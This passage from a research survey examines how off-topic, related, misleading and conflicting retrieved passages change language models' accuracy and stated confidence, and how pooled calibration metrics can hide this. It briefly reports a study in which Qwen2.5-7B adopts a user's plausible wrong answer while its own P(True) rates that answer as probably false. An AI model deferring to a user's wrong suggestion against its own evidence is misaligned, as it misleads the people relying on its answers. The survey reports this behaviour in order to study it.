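The Brier score understates the damage to Qwen's calibration in Chinese, because it also depends on accuracy. Qwen was right on 41.1% of the questions it answered without passages and 16.8% with ten negatives. A model that always gave its true accuracy $p$ as its confidence would have a Brier score of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.242 without passages and 0.140 with ten negatives. Qwen's actual score rose only from 0.250 to 0.261, but if these accuracy figures come from the same Chinese questions, its gap above this baseline grew from 0.008 to 0.121.

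For the breakdown by knowledge level, Zhou and colleagues measured confidence by how consistent a model's repeated answers were. Without passages, the models were slightly underconfident on highly known questions and overconfident on the rest. With ten negative passages, they became strongly overconfident, and their accuracy on highly known questions fell noticeably. With one positive passage, they were underconfident at every level except "unknown", where a model has no stored answer to check the passage against.

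Accuracy on weakly known and unknown questions rose with ten negative passages, perhaps because some passages helped. Refusals also rose at every level of knowledge, and Qwen's overall refusal rate went from 2.7% to 36.3%. If the model mostly refused questions it would have got wrong, accuracy on the rest would rise even if the passages didn't help.

### Why stated confidence and entropy can rise together

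*Lost in the Noise* found that hard negatives raised token entropy, which suggests lower confidence, while Liu and colleagues found that useless text raised stated confidence. The studies used different models and texts, but the same answer could show both effects.

Suppose a distractor changes the probabilities of the two leading candidate answers from 0.95 and 0.05 to 0.60 and 0.40, raising the entropy from 0.20 to 0.67. The model still chooses the first candidate, then writes down its confidence. By that point the prompt contains the chosen answer and a passage that seems to support it, so the model may write 95% where it would otherwise have written 85%. This stated confidence can reflect the apparent support for the chosen answer without reflecting how close the other candidate came.

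Entropy can also rise for reasons unrelated to the answer. Zhang, Verma and colleagues (2024) found in *Prompting the Unknown* that responses became less predictable when a prompt included meaningful text about other subjects. In their model of prompting, such text makes it less clear what the prompt is about, so more kinds of response become plausible. In a long chain of reasoning, many of the uncertain tokens may concern wording or the next step, even if the model always reaches the same answer.

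Evidence from models' hidden states also suggests that stated confidence is partly separate from the internal estimate of accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the directions carrying information about accuracy and about stated confidence were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. A passage could therefore change the confidence a model states without changing its internal estimate of accuracy.

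*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) compared confidence signals by following the same answers through a conversation. After Qwen2.5-7B answered a question, the user asked again, agreed, or proposed an answer. When the user proposed a plausible wrong answer, the model often adopted it. On questions where the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one, P(True), the probability it gives to "true" when asked to judge its own answer, fell by 0.85 on average. By this measure, the model rated the answer it had adopted as probably false.

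Stated confidence fell as the conversation went on, even when accuracy was flat or rising, while the probability of the answer's tokens often rose. After a single user turn, expected calibration error (ECE) fell for stated confidence, rose for token probability and hardly changed for P(True). A user's wrong suggestion puts a wrong answer into the prompt much as a misleading retrieved passage does, and whether the model seems more or less confident afterwards depends on which signal is measured.

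A model's stated confidence may partly measure its commitment to an answer. Tran describes a finding from *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) that, in several models, stated confidence predicted whether the model would later give or withhold its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. But Ghosh and colleagues found almost no such link in small Qwen2.5 models.

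A model's stated confidence can also depend on how famous the subject is. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) tested models on knowledge conflicts and compared their self-rated confidence with the subject's fame and with whether they had known the fact beforehand. For GPT-4o, confidence had a correlation of 0.31 with fame and 0.21 with knowledge. For Claude, both correlations were about 0.38. A conflicting passage about a famous person may therefore leave stated confidence high even if the model never knew the fact.

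### Evidence from frontier models

No published test seems to separate the four kinds of passage and measure the confidence of 2026 frontier models. The closest is *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, in which Sánchez (2026) asked models 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents. The models attempted each question three times, using search tools on either just the files containing the answers or the full folder, which also contained noise.

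The next table shows the split for two of the six models. The means come from the study's grouped confidence data and exclude four Fable 5 answers, all wrong, that had no stated confidence.

| Model and files | Mean stated confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, answer files only | 98.5% | 82.9% | 15.6 points |
| GPT-5.6-sol, full folder | 97.7% | 78.9% | 18.8 points |
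| Fable 5, answer files only | 91.8% | 89.4% | 2.4 points |
| Fable 5, full folder | 88.2% | 80.5% | 7.7 points |

Both models became more overconfident because their accuracy fell by more than their confidence. Fable 5's confidence fell by 3.6 points and its accuracy by 8.9 points. GPT-5.6-sol's accuracy fell by 4.0 points, which could be chance with so few questions, while its confidence stayed close to 98%. Neither model showed the rise in confidence that Liu and colleagues found with useless text.

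Across all six models, 72% of the wrong answers in the full folder had a stated confidence of at least 80. The grading rejected some correct answers for their wording, and a provisional regrading lowered this share to about half. The results also don't separate the effect of distraction from the difficulty of search. A model might have failed to open the right file, and Fable 5 gave 55% of its answers in the full folder only after using up its search budget.

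*ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested recent models without added passages, found that larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones of the same generation. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a Brier score of 0.103, against 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Results from models with 8 billion parameters may therefore overstate the problem in the largest ones.

However, a well-calibrated model can still be swayed by contradiction. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally gave higher confidence to correct answers than to wrong ones, but it was extremely susceptible to explicit contradiction in the prompt.

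### Distractors as a test of confidence

If uncertain answers change more easily, a system can use distractors to find them. Jawad and Caragea (2026), in *CaliDist*, developed such a method for tasks with a fixed list of labels. They first record the model's answer $\hat{y}$ and its confidence $p$. They then repeat the question with $k$ distractors, each in favour of a label the model didn't choose, and record the new answers $\tilde{y}_j$ and confidences $p_j$. Two quantities measure instability:

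$$\mu = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}[\tilde{y}_j \neq \hat{y}]\,p_j \qquad\qquad \delta = \Bigl|\,p - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j\Bigr|$$

The first is high when the model changes its answer and is confident in the new one. The second is high when average confidence shifts, in either direction. The reliability score is

$$\lambda = \frac{1-\mu}{\delta + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose the original confidence is 0.9. One distractor leaves the answer unchanged with confidence 0.7, and another changes it with confidence 0.8. Then $\mu$ is 0.4, $\delta$ is 0.15 and $\lambda$ is 4. The method rescales $\lambda$ to a range from 0 to 10 and converts it into a factor between 0 and 1, using two parameters fitted on 200 labelled examples. It multiplies the original confidence by that factor and leaves the answer as it was.

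Jawad and Caragea tested the method on seven datasets, mostly classification and multiple-choice tasks. With distractors that assert a wrong label, it reduced average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.152 to 0.044 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.263 to 0.038 for Qwen3-8B when token probabilities served as the original confidence. Accuracy was often above 80% for answers that stayed stable under distraction and much lower for unstable ones.

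Part of this improvement would have occurred without any distractors. These models were overconfident, and CaliDist can only lower confidence, so even a constant reduction fitted to labelled examples would have helped. A fairer comparison is with other methods fitted to the same 200 examples. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, CaliDist had a lower ECE than vector scaling (0.028 against 0.035) but a worse Brier score (0.190 against 0.183). On a paraphrase dataset, it was slightly better on both.

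A rise in AUROC is stronger evidence that the distractors add information, because AUROC depends only on how the confidences rank, and multiplying them all by the same number can't change that. For Qwen3-8B, AUROC rose on all four datasets for which the study gives it, including from 0.700 to 0.776 on CommonsenseQA.

The method works less well with stated confidence. Average ECE for GPT-4o-mini was 0.119 before adjustment and between 0.109 and 0.122 after it, depending on the style of distractor. For Gemini 2.0 Flash it was 0.127 before and between 0.123 and 0.130 after. One possible reason is that, in the formula, if a model states the same number every time, $\delta$ is zero and $\lambda$ becomes very large. Rescaling to a range from 0 to 10 would then push nearly all the other scores towards zero, so most answers would get almost the same adjustment.

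The distractors cover only part of the range discussed here. One style is an assertion of a wrong answer, for instance one attributed to Wikipedia. Another is a question about whether the answer could be something else, and the third is a false cue inserted into the text the model must classify. All three point towards a wrong label, so the method measures resistance to conflicting and suggestive text, but doesn't show whether off-topic or related passages would be equally informative. It also can't detect wrong answers that the model gives consistently, because stable answers get a high reliability score. The method is also harder to apply to open questions, which don't come with a list of wrong answers to suggest.

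### The expected pattern for each kind

The evidence on confidence is indirect for misleading passages. In the study by Wu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose "I'm not sure" less often with related but misleading passages than with unrelated ones, which suggests that it commits to an answer more readily. Misleading passages can also supply apparent reasons for a wrong answer, so models' stated confidence probably stays high. "Measured" in the table refers mainly to the two 8-billion-parameter models that Liu and colleagues tested.

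| Kind | Usual error | Expected movement of stated confidence | Likely reason | Measured or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic | Declines a question it could answer | Rises beside a gold passage; falls when alone | More text, or contrast with the gold passage; when alone, nothing in the prompt answers the question | Rise measured; fall inferred from ECE |
| Related | Declines, or sometimes gives an unsupported answer | Rises beside a gold passage; probably falls when alone | As for off-topic text, but the model detects the missing answer less reliably | Rise measured; fall inferred |
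| Misleading | Gives the specific wrong answer that the passage suggests | Stays high or rises, even if entropy also rises | The passage supplies apparent reasons for the answer | Inferred; fewer "not sure" replies measured in older models |
| Conflicting | Repeats the answer that the passage asserts | Hardly changes while accuracy falls sharply | The model commits to one side and gives the other too little weight | Measured for passages that contradict a gold passage; inferred for those that contradict only stored knowledge |

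## What goes wrong when the kinds are pooled

The four kinds of passage affect accuracy and confidence differently, so an average score depends on how many of each kind the test contains. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.75. With off-topic passages, 85% of its answers are right, so it is underconfident by 0.10. With conflicting passages, 40% are right, so it is overconfident by 0.35. The average size of the two gaps is 0.225. The table shows the effect of pooling the answers.

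| Off-topic / conflicting | Pooled accuracy | Pooled gap | Weighted average of the separate gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.225 |
| 80% / 20% | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| 20% / 80% | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

With the 80/20 mix, the model looks almost perfectly calibrated. But a user whose search returned a conflicting passage sees 75% confidence on answers that are right 40% of the time.

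The pooled gap is smaller because errors in opposite directions cancel. If a share $w_k$ of the answers in one confidence group comes from kind $k$, with accuracy $a_k$ and confidence $c_k$, then

$$\Bigl|\sum_k w_k (a_k - c_k)\Bigr| \le \sum_k w_k\,|a_k - c_k|$$

The left side is the pooled gap. As long as every kind goes into the same confidence groups, pooling can hide miscalibration but can't exaggerate it.

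AUROC can mislead in the other direction. Suppose the model instead states 0.80 for every answer after an off-topic passage and 0.70 for every answer after a conflicting one. Within each kind, confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, so AUROC is 0.5. In an equal mix of the two kinds, AUROC is 0.74 because the model states lower confidence on the prompts it more often gets wrong. This difference is useful, but not in a system whose searches return only one kind of passage.

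### A new retriever can change the score

If a new retriever shifted the mix in the example from 80/20 to 50/50, the pooled gap would rise from 0.01 to 0.125 with no change in the model. The reverse shift would look like a large improvement in calibration.

The mix of distractors varies in practice. Using the same retriever for both datasets, Park and Lee found no answer string in the top five documents for 24% of questions in TriviaQA and 35% in WebQuestions. Amiraz et al. and Cuconasu et al. both found that stronger retrievers also return more of the passages that distract models.

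Liu and colleagues ran the same models with two retrievers, the keyword method BM25 and the vector-based Contriever. Llama-3.1-8B's average ECE was almost the same with both, at 0.409 with BM25 and 0.423 with Contriever. But its ECE on HotpotQA was higher with Contriever (0.585, compared with 0.496 for BM25), while on StrategyQA it was lower (0.167, compared with 0.205). They did not count the kinds of passage each retriever returned, and the retrievers may also differ in how often they find a gold passage, so the cause of these differences is uncertain.

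### Tests that share a name

Studies that seem to measure the same thing often differ in ways that would change their conclusions, most often in what they call "irrelevant". *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares seven techniques for controlling how much a model relies on its context. In one of its datasets, CounterFact, the irrelevant text is a randomly chosen fact. In its version of Natural Questions, the irrelevant text comes from the same Wikipedia page as the gold passage. It is the paragraph that a reranker judged most relevant, excluding the gold passage, so it is related or even misleading.

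Among the best trade-offs they list, the highest rate at which a model kept its closed-book answer despite irrelevant text was 100% on CounterFact and 73.3% on Natural Questions. The CounterFact result alone would suggest that models can learn to ignore irrelevant text completely. Part of the difference may come from the questions, since CounterFact consists of facts that at least one small model had memorised.

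*RbFT* (2025) uses "irrelevant" only for documents sampled from the whole collection. It calls low-ranked search results, such as those below 50th place, "noisy" and likens them to hard negatives. But useless passages distract less the lower they rank, so tests with these noisy documents probably understate the harm from useless passages at the top of a search.

Researchers can also mistake an effect of length for an effect of topic. When *MUDDLE* increased the number of added documents from two to four, gpt-5-mini lost 3.0 points with on-topic documents and 1.9 with random ones. Without the random documents for comparison, researchers would have attributed the whole 3.0-point loss to topic.

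Two methods can rank differently depending on whether the prompt contains a gold passage. Amiraz and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B either on reranked search results or on the most distracting passages they could find. The table gives accuracy in percent on two test sets.

| Test set and training passages | Relevant passage in prompt | No relevant passage | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, reranked results | 63.2 | 19.9 | 47.0 |
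| Natural Questions, most distracting | 59.8 | 32.0 | 49.4 |
| PopQA, reranked results | 75.1 | 18.0 | 51.2 |
| PopQA, most distracting | 71.2 | 21.6 | 50.4 |

Training on distracting passages helped when the prompt had no relevant passage and hurt when it had one. On Natural Questions, it scores higher overall as long as fewer than about 78% of prompts contain a relevant passage, and the figures imply that about 63% did. On PopQA, the break-even point is 48% and the actual share was about 58%, so the other method scored slightly higher, though not significantly. The ranking in the overall column therefore depends on the share of prompts that contain a relevant passage.

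How informative a model's stated confidence looks also depends on the test. In Liu and colleagues' tests with off-topic passages, Llama's stated confidence looked nearly useless when a gold passage was also present (AUROC 0.549) and fairly informative when there was none (AUROC 0.738).

Whether the model is allowed to decline to answer matters as much. In *The Power of Noise*, Cuconasu and colleagues reported a benefit from adding random documents. *Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG* (2024) did not reproduce it and found that added documents lowered correctness however similar they were to the question. Mazuryk and colleagues later showed that much of the benefit for Llama2 depended on an instruction that let it decline to answer.

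A high abstention rate isn't evidence of good judgement either. For questions from Natural Questions whose answer wasn't in the documents, Park and Lee found that Gemma correctly replied "unanswerable" 52.4% of the time and Llama2 only 2.8%. But Gemma also gave that reply to 28.6% of the questions whose answer was in the documents, compared with 0.7% for Llama2, and a test made up only of unanswerable questions would not have shown this.

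How a study treats refusals also changes its calibration scores. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and answers the rest with 0.8 confidence and 0.6 accuracy. If the study leaves out refusals, as Zhou and colleagues do, ECE is 0.20. If it counts them as wrong answers with zero confidence, ECE is 0.12.

Pooling passages that lack the answer with passages that contain a false one hides a large difference in how often models answer. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gave three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters five passages per question and told them to abstain if the passages were insufficient. When all five lacked the answer, the models answered at most 3% of the questions. When one of the five contained a false answer, they answered 41.6% on average, and between 13.6% and 74.3% depending on the model and dataset. An equal mix of the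 two tests would give a rate of a little over 20%, which is far from the average for either test.

Setiawan calls the false passages misleading, but they assert an answer, so by the tests used here they are conflicting, or unopposed if the model had no answer of its own. The benchmark also counts any answer given with these passages as a failure, even a correct one. This hardly mattered for the models tested, only 3% of whose answers were correct, but it would penalise a stronger model that recognised the error and answered from memory.

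"Conflict" also covers two different cases. Park and Lee's conflicting documents contradict each other, so a model can detect the problem by comparing them. Setiawan places one false passage among four that contain no answer, so only the model's stored knowledge can contradict it. A system that compares passages could do well on Park and Lee's test and still accept every false passage in Setiawan's. Jeripity Venkata treats disagreement between passages as a form of competition with memory, because models prefer the passage that matches their stored answer. That account can apply only when the model has a stored answer.

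The wording of false passages matters too, as the early dispute over whether models are stubborn or receptive showed. CounterFact's conflicting contexts are single altered facts, such as a sentence that moves Barack Obama's birthplace from Hawaii to France. Hagström and colleagues found that three of the techniques made nearly every model follow such sentences almost perfectly, but none brought comparable gains on Natural Questions or on DRUID, a collection of claims and evidence from the web. Instruction tuning correlated with higher scores on DRUID's conflicting evidence (0.40) and lower scores on CounterFact's (−0.36), so testing on only one of these datasets would give the wrong direction for the other.

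### Why one target can't serve every kind

A natural definition of robustness is invariance, meaning that adding a distractor does not change the model's answer or confidence. Apart from the small exceptions described earlier, this definition suits off-topic, related and misleading passages, which contain little or no evidence about the answer. It assumes that the model may use its stored knowledge. If the instructions restrict the model to the documents and none contains the answer, it should abstain.

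Invariance is the wrong goal for conflicting context, because a model that never changed its answer when a passage contradicted it could never learn that its knowledge was out of date. How far the model should shift toward the passage's claim depends on how reliable the source is, as the earlier Bayes' rule example showed.

Hagström and colleagues score the kinds of context differently. With a gold or conflicting passage, the model succeeds if it gives the passage's answer. With an irrelevant passage, it succeeds if it keeps its own answer. Techniques that improved one behaviour tended to damage the other. A technique that suppresses the attention heads associated with memory improved results on conflicting passages and lowered them on irrelevant ones, while a decoding method designed for irrelevant text did the reverse. On Natural Questions and DRUID, the average change over all kinds was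 close to zero, so a reader who saw only that average could easily conclude that the techniques do nothing.

Hagström and colleagues' target for conflicting context has its own weakness, because it rewards a model for following a passage whether or not the passage is true. A model that still answers Hawaii after reading that Obama was born in France is correct, but it misses the target. Larger models generally scored lower on CounterFact, and Hagström and colleagues suggest that these models rely more on their stored knowledge.

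### NOVA's three rules

Liu and colleagues propose separate rules for different situations. Let $f(q, P)$ be the model's answer and confidence for a question $q$ with passages $P$, and let $f(q, \varnothing)$ be its answer and confidence without any passages.

1. Conflict independence: if any passage supports a wrong answer, the model should return to its stored knowledge, so $f(q, P) \approx f(q, \varnothing)$.
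2. Noise invariance: irrelevant passages $P_{\text{irr}}$ should make no difference, so $f(q, P) \approx f(q, P \setminus P_{\text{irr}})$.
3. Parametric fallback: if there is no gold passage, the model should again return to its stored knowledge.

The second and third rules are forms of invariance and are mostly sensible. The first is harder to defend because a model can detect that passages disagree but not which one is wrong. In practice, following the rule means setting aside the gold passage along with the false one.

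The rule can produce a wrong answer when a newer document is correct. In the earlier case, a model trained before Spain won the 2026 men's football World Cup is asked who the champions are. The search returns an old article that names Argentina and a match report that names Spain. Because the passages disagree, the rule sends the model back to its stored answer, Argentina, with its original confidence. The old article and the model's memory agree, but both predate the final, and a reader who checked the dates would answer Spain. If the search returned only the match report, the formal rule wouldn't apply, because no passage would be wrong. But Liu and colleagues' explanation extends the fallback to passages that contradict only the model's stored knowledge, so the correct report would still have no effect.

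The confidence would be wrong as well, because a stored answer is less likely to be right when a passage disagrees with it. Suppose a model's stored answers are right 90% of the time, its passages are right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. Then only the stored answer is right on 4.5% of questions, only the passage is right on 9.5%, and both are wrong on 0.5%. If the stored answer and the passage never make the same mistake, they disagree on 14.5% of questions. The stored answer is right in only 31% of those disagreements, but a model that returned to its closed-book confidence would state 90%.

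The four models that Liu and colleagues tested were also poorly calibrated when they answered without passages. Their average ECE was between 0.538 and 0.682, worse than with real search results. A model that followed the first rule exactly would therefore reproduce this poorly calibrated confidence.

Liu and colleagues concede that contradictory passages may be correct and stored knowledge may be out of date. They describe the rule as a cautious way to improve calibration, not as the best way to find the right answer. They also suggest that a model could express high uncertainty instead of returning to its stored knowledge. This is usually the better policy, because it would at least lower the model's confidence in Argentina.

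Their training did improve calibration. They test the first rule on questions with at least two passages that directly address the answer. When they replaced the replies to only those questions with the trained model's, Llama's average ECE over the whole test fell from 0.411 to 0.336. But that model was trained on all three rules and selected for accurate confidence, so the improvement can't be credited to the first rule alone.

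Setiawan tested a related policy, which makes the system abstain when a confident closed-book answer differs from the one it drew from the passages. This cut the rate of answers to false passages from 41.6% to 13.3% but discarded many correct answers. A less strict check, which used a separate model to test whether the passages contradicted the closed-book answer, kept more of the correct answers but failed when the closed-book answer and the false passage contained the same mistake.

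The first rule is a reasonable stopgap when false passages are common and nothing indicates which source to trust. But people look up news, prices and office-holders because the facts change, so applying the rule there loses much of the benefit of searching.

### One scale or four kinds

Amiraz and colleagues offer a serious alternative to sorting passages into kinds. They measure how distracting each passage is on a continuous scale, which they call the distracting effect. Scores were largely consistent across their models and predicted harm when a passage appeared beside a gold passage. Ranking passages by this score may be enough for someone who wants difficult training examples.

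Jawad and Caragea similarly call their calibration method distractor-agnostic, because any added text that measurably changes the model's behaviour can serve as a signal.

A real passage can also belong to more than one kind. A single web page can contain off-topic material, a date that could be mistaken for the answer and a false statement. *Noise-Robust Abstractive Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2025) notes that under a detailed classification some documents belong to several groups, so it uses only two groups, irrelevant documents and documents with factual errors.

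These are good reasons not to expect clean boundaries between the kinds, but a single scale leaves out too much to replace them. A correct answer from memory raises the score as much as a repeated error does, and one passage can score very differently for two models. The scale also covers conflict poorly, because Amiraz and colleagues designed none of their four types of generated passage to state a false answer outright. Passages with the same score can also call for different remedies. A model that answers from a related passage needs to detect that the answer is missing, while a model that repeats a false claim needs a way to check whether the claim is true.

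The scale can count a correct passage as a distractor. In Park and Lee's OPEC example, the reference answer is 14 countries, but the newer document gives 15. Amiraz and colleagues' filter removes only passages that support the reference answer, so it would keep the newer document, which would probably score as highly distracting because it answers the question directly.

The two approaches work well together, since a study can report the spread of scores within each kind. For mixed passages, annotators can label each claim instead of the whole text, or keep a separate mixed group. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) similarly grades the parts of a question separately, because a model may need to answer one part and abstain on another. Even the study of compression, which was designed to use as few groups as possible, kept false documents apart from irrelevant ones and found that the irrelevant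 ones had little effect on the more capable systems it tested.

### What a study should report

The following is about the least that would let a reader keep the kinds apart:

1. The number of passages of each kind, the rule for sorting them, and how often annotators agreed.
2. Whether each prompt contained a gold passage, and the number, length and order of the other passages.
3. The exact instructions, including whether the model could use its own knowledge and whether it could abstain.
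4. Each model's closed-book answer to each question, and whether it was correct.
5. For conflicting passages, what they contradict (the model, another passage or both), how the researchers wrote them, and results for true passages as well as false ones.
6. Correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions for each kind, with the share of wrong answers that came from the passage.
7. Accuracy, mean confidence, ECE and AUROC for each kind, with the confidence signal named and the treatment of refusals stated.

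Comparisons between kinds of distractor should use the same questions for each kind. *MUDDLE* does this and averages the difference on each question, which is the only way to detect effects of a few points. Sometimes a question can't be given both kinds. Setiawan, for example, could build a clean false passage for only 202 of 500 questions from Natural Questions. The comparison should then cover only the questions that have both versions.

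A study can still publish a pooled score if it states the mix. If it also gives the accuracy and confidence for each kind within each confidence group, readers can recalculate the score for their own searches. In the invented example, if a search system returned 5% conflicting passages and 95% off-topic ones, the model would have an accuracy of 0.83 and appear underconfident by 0.08. Its answers after a conflicting passage would still be right only 40% of the time.
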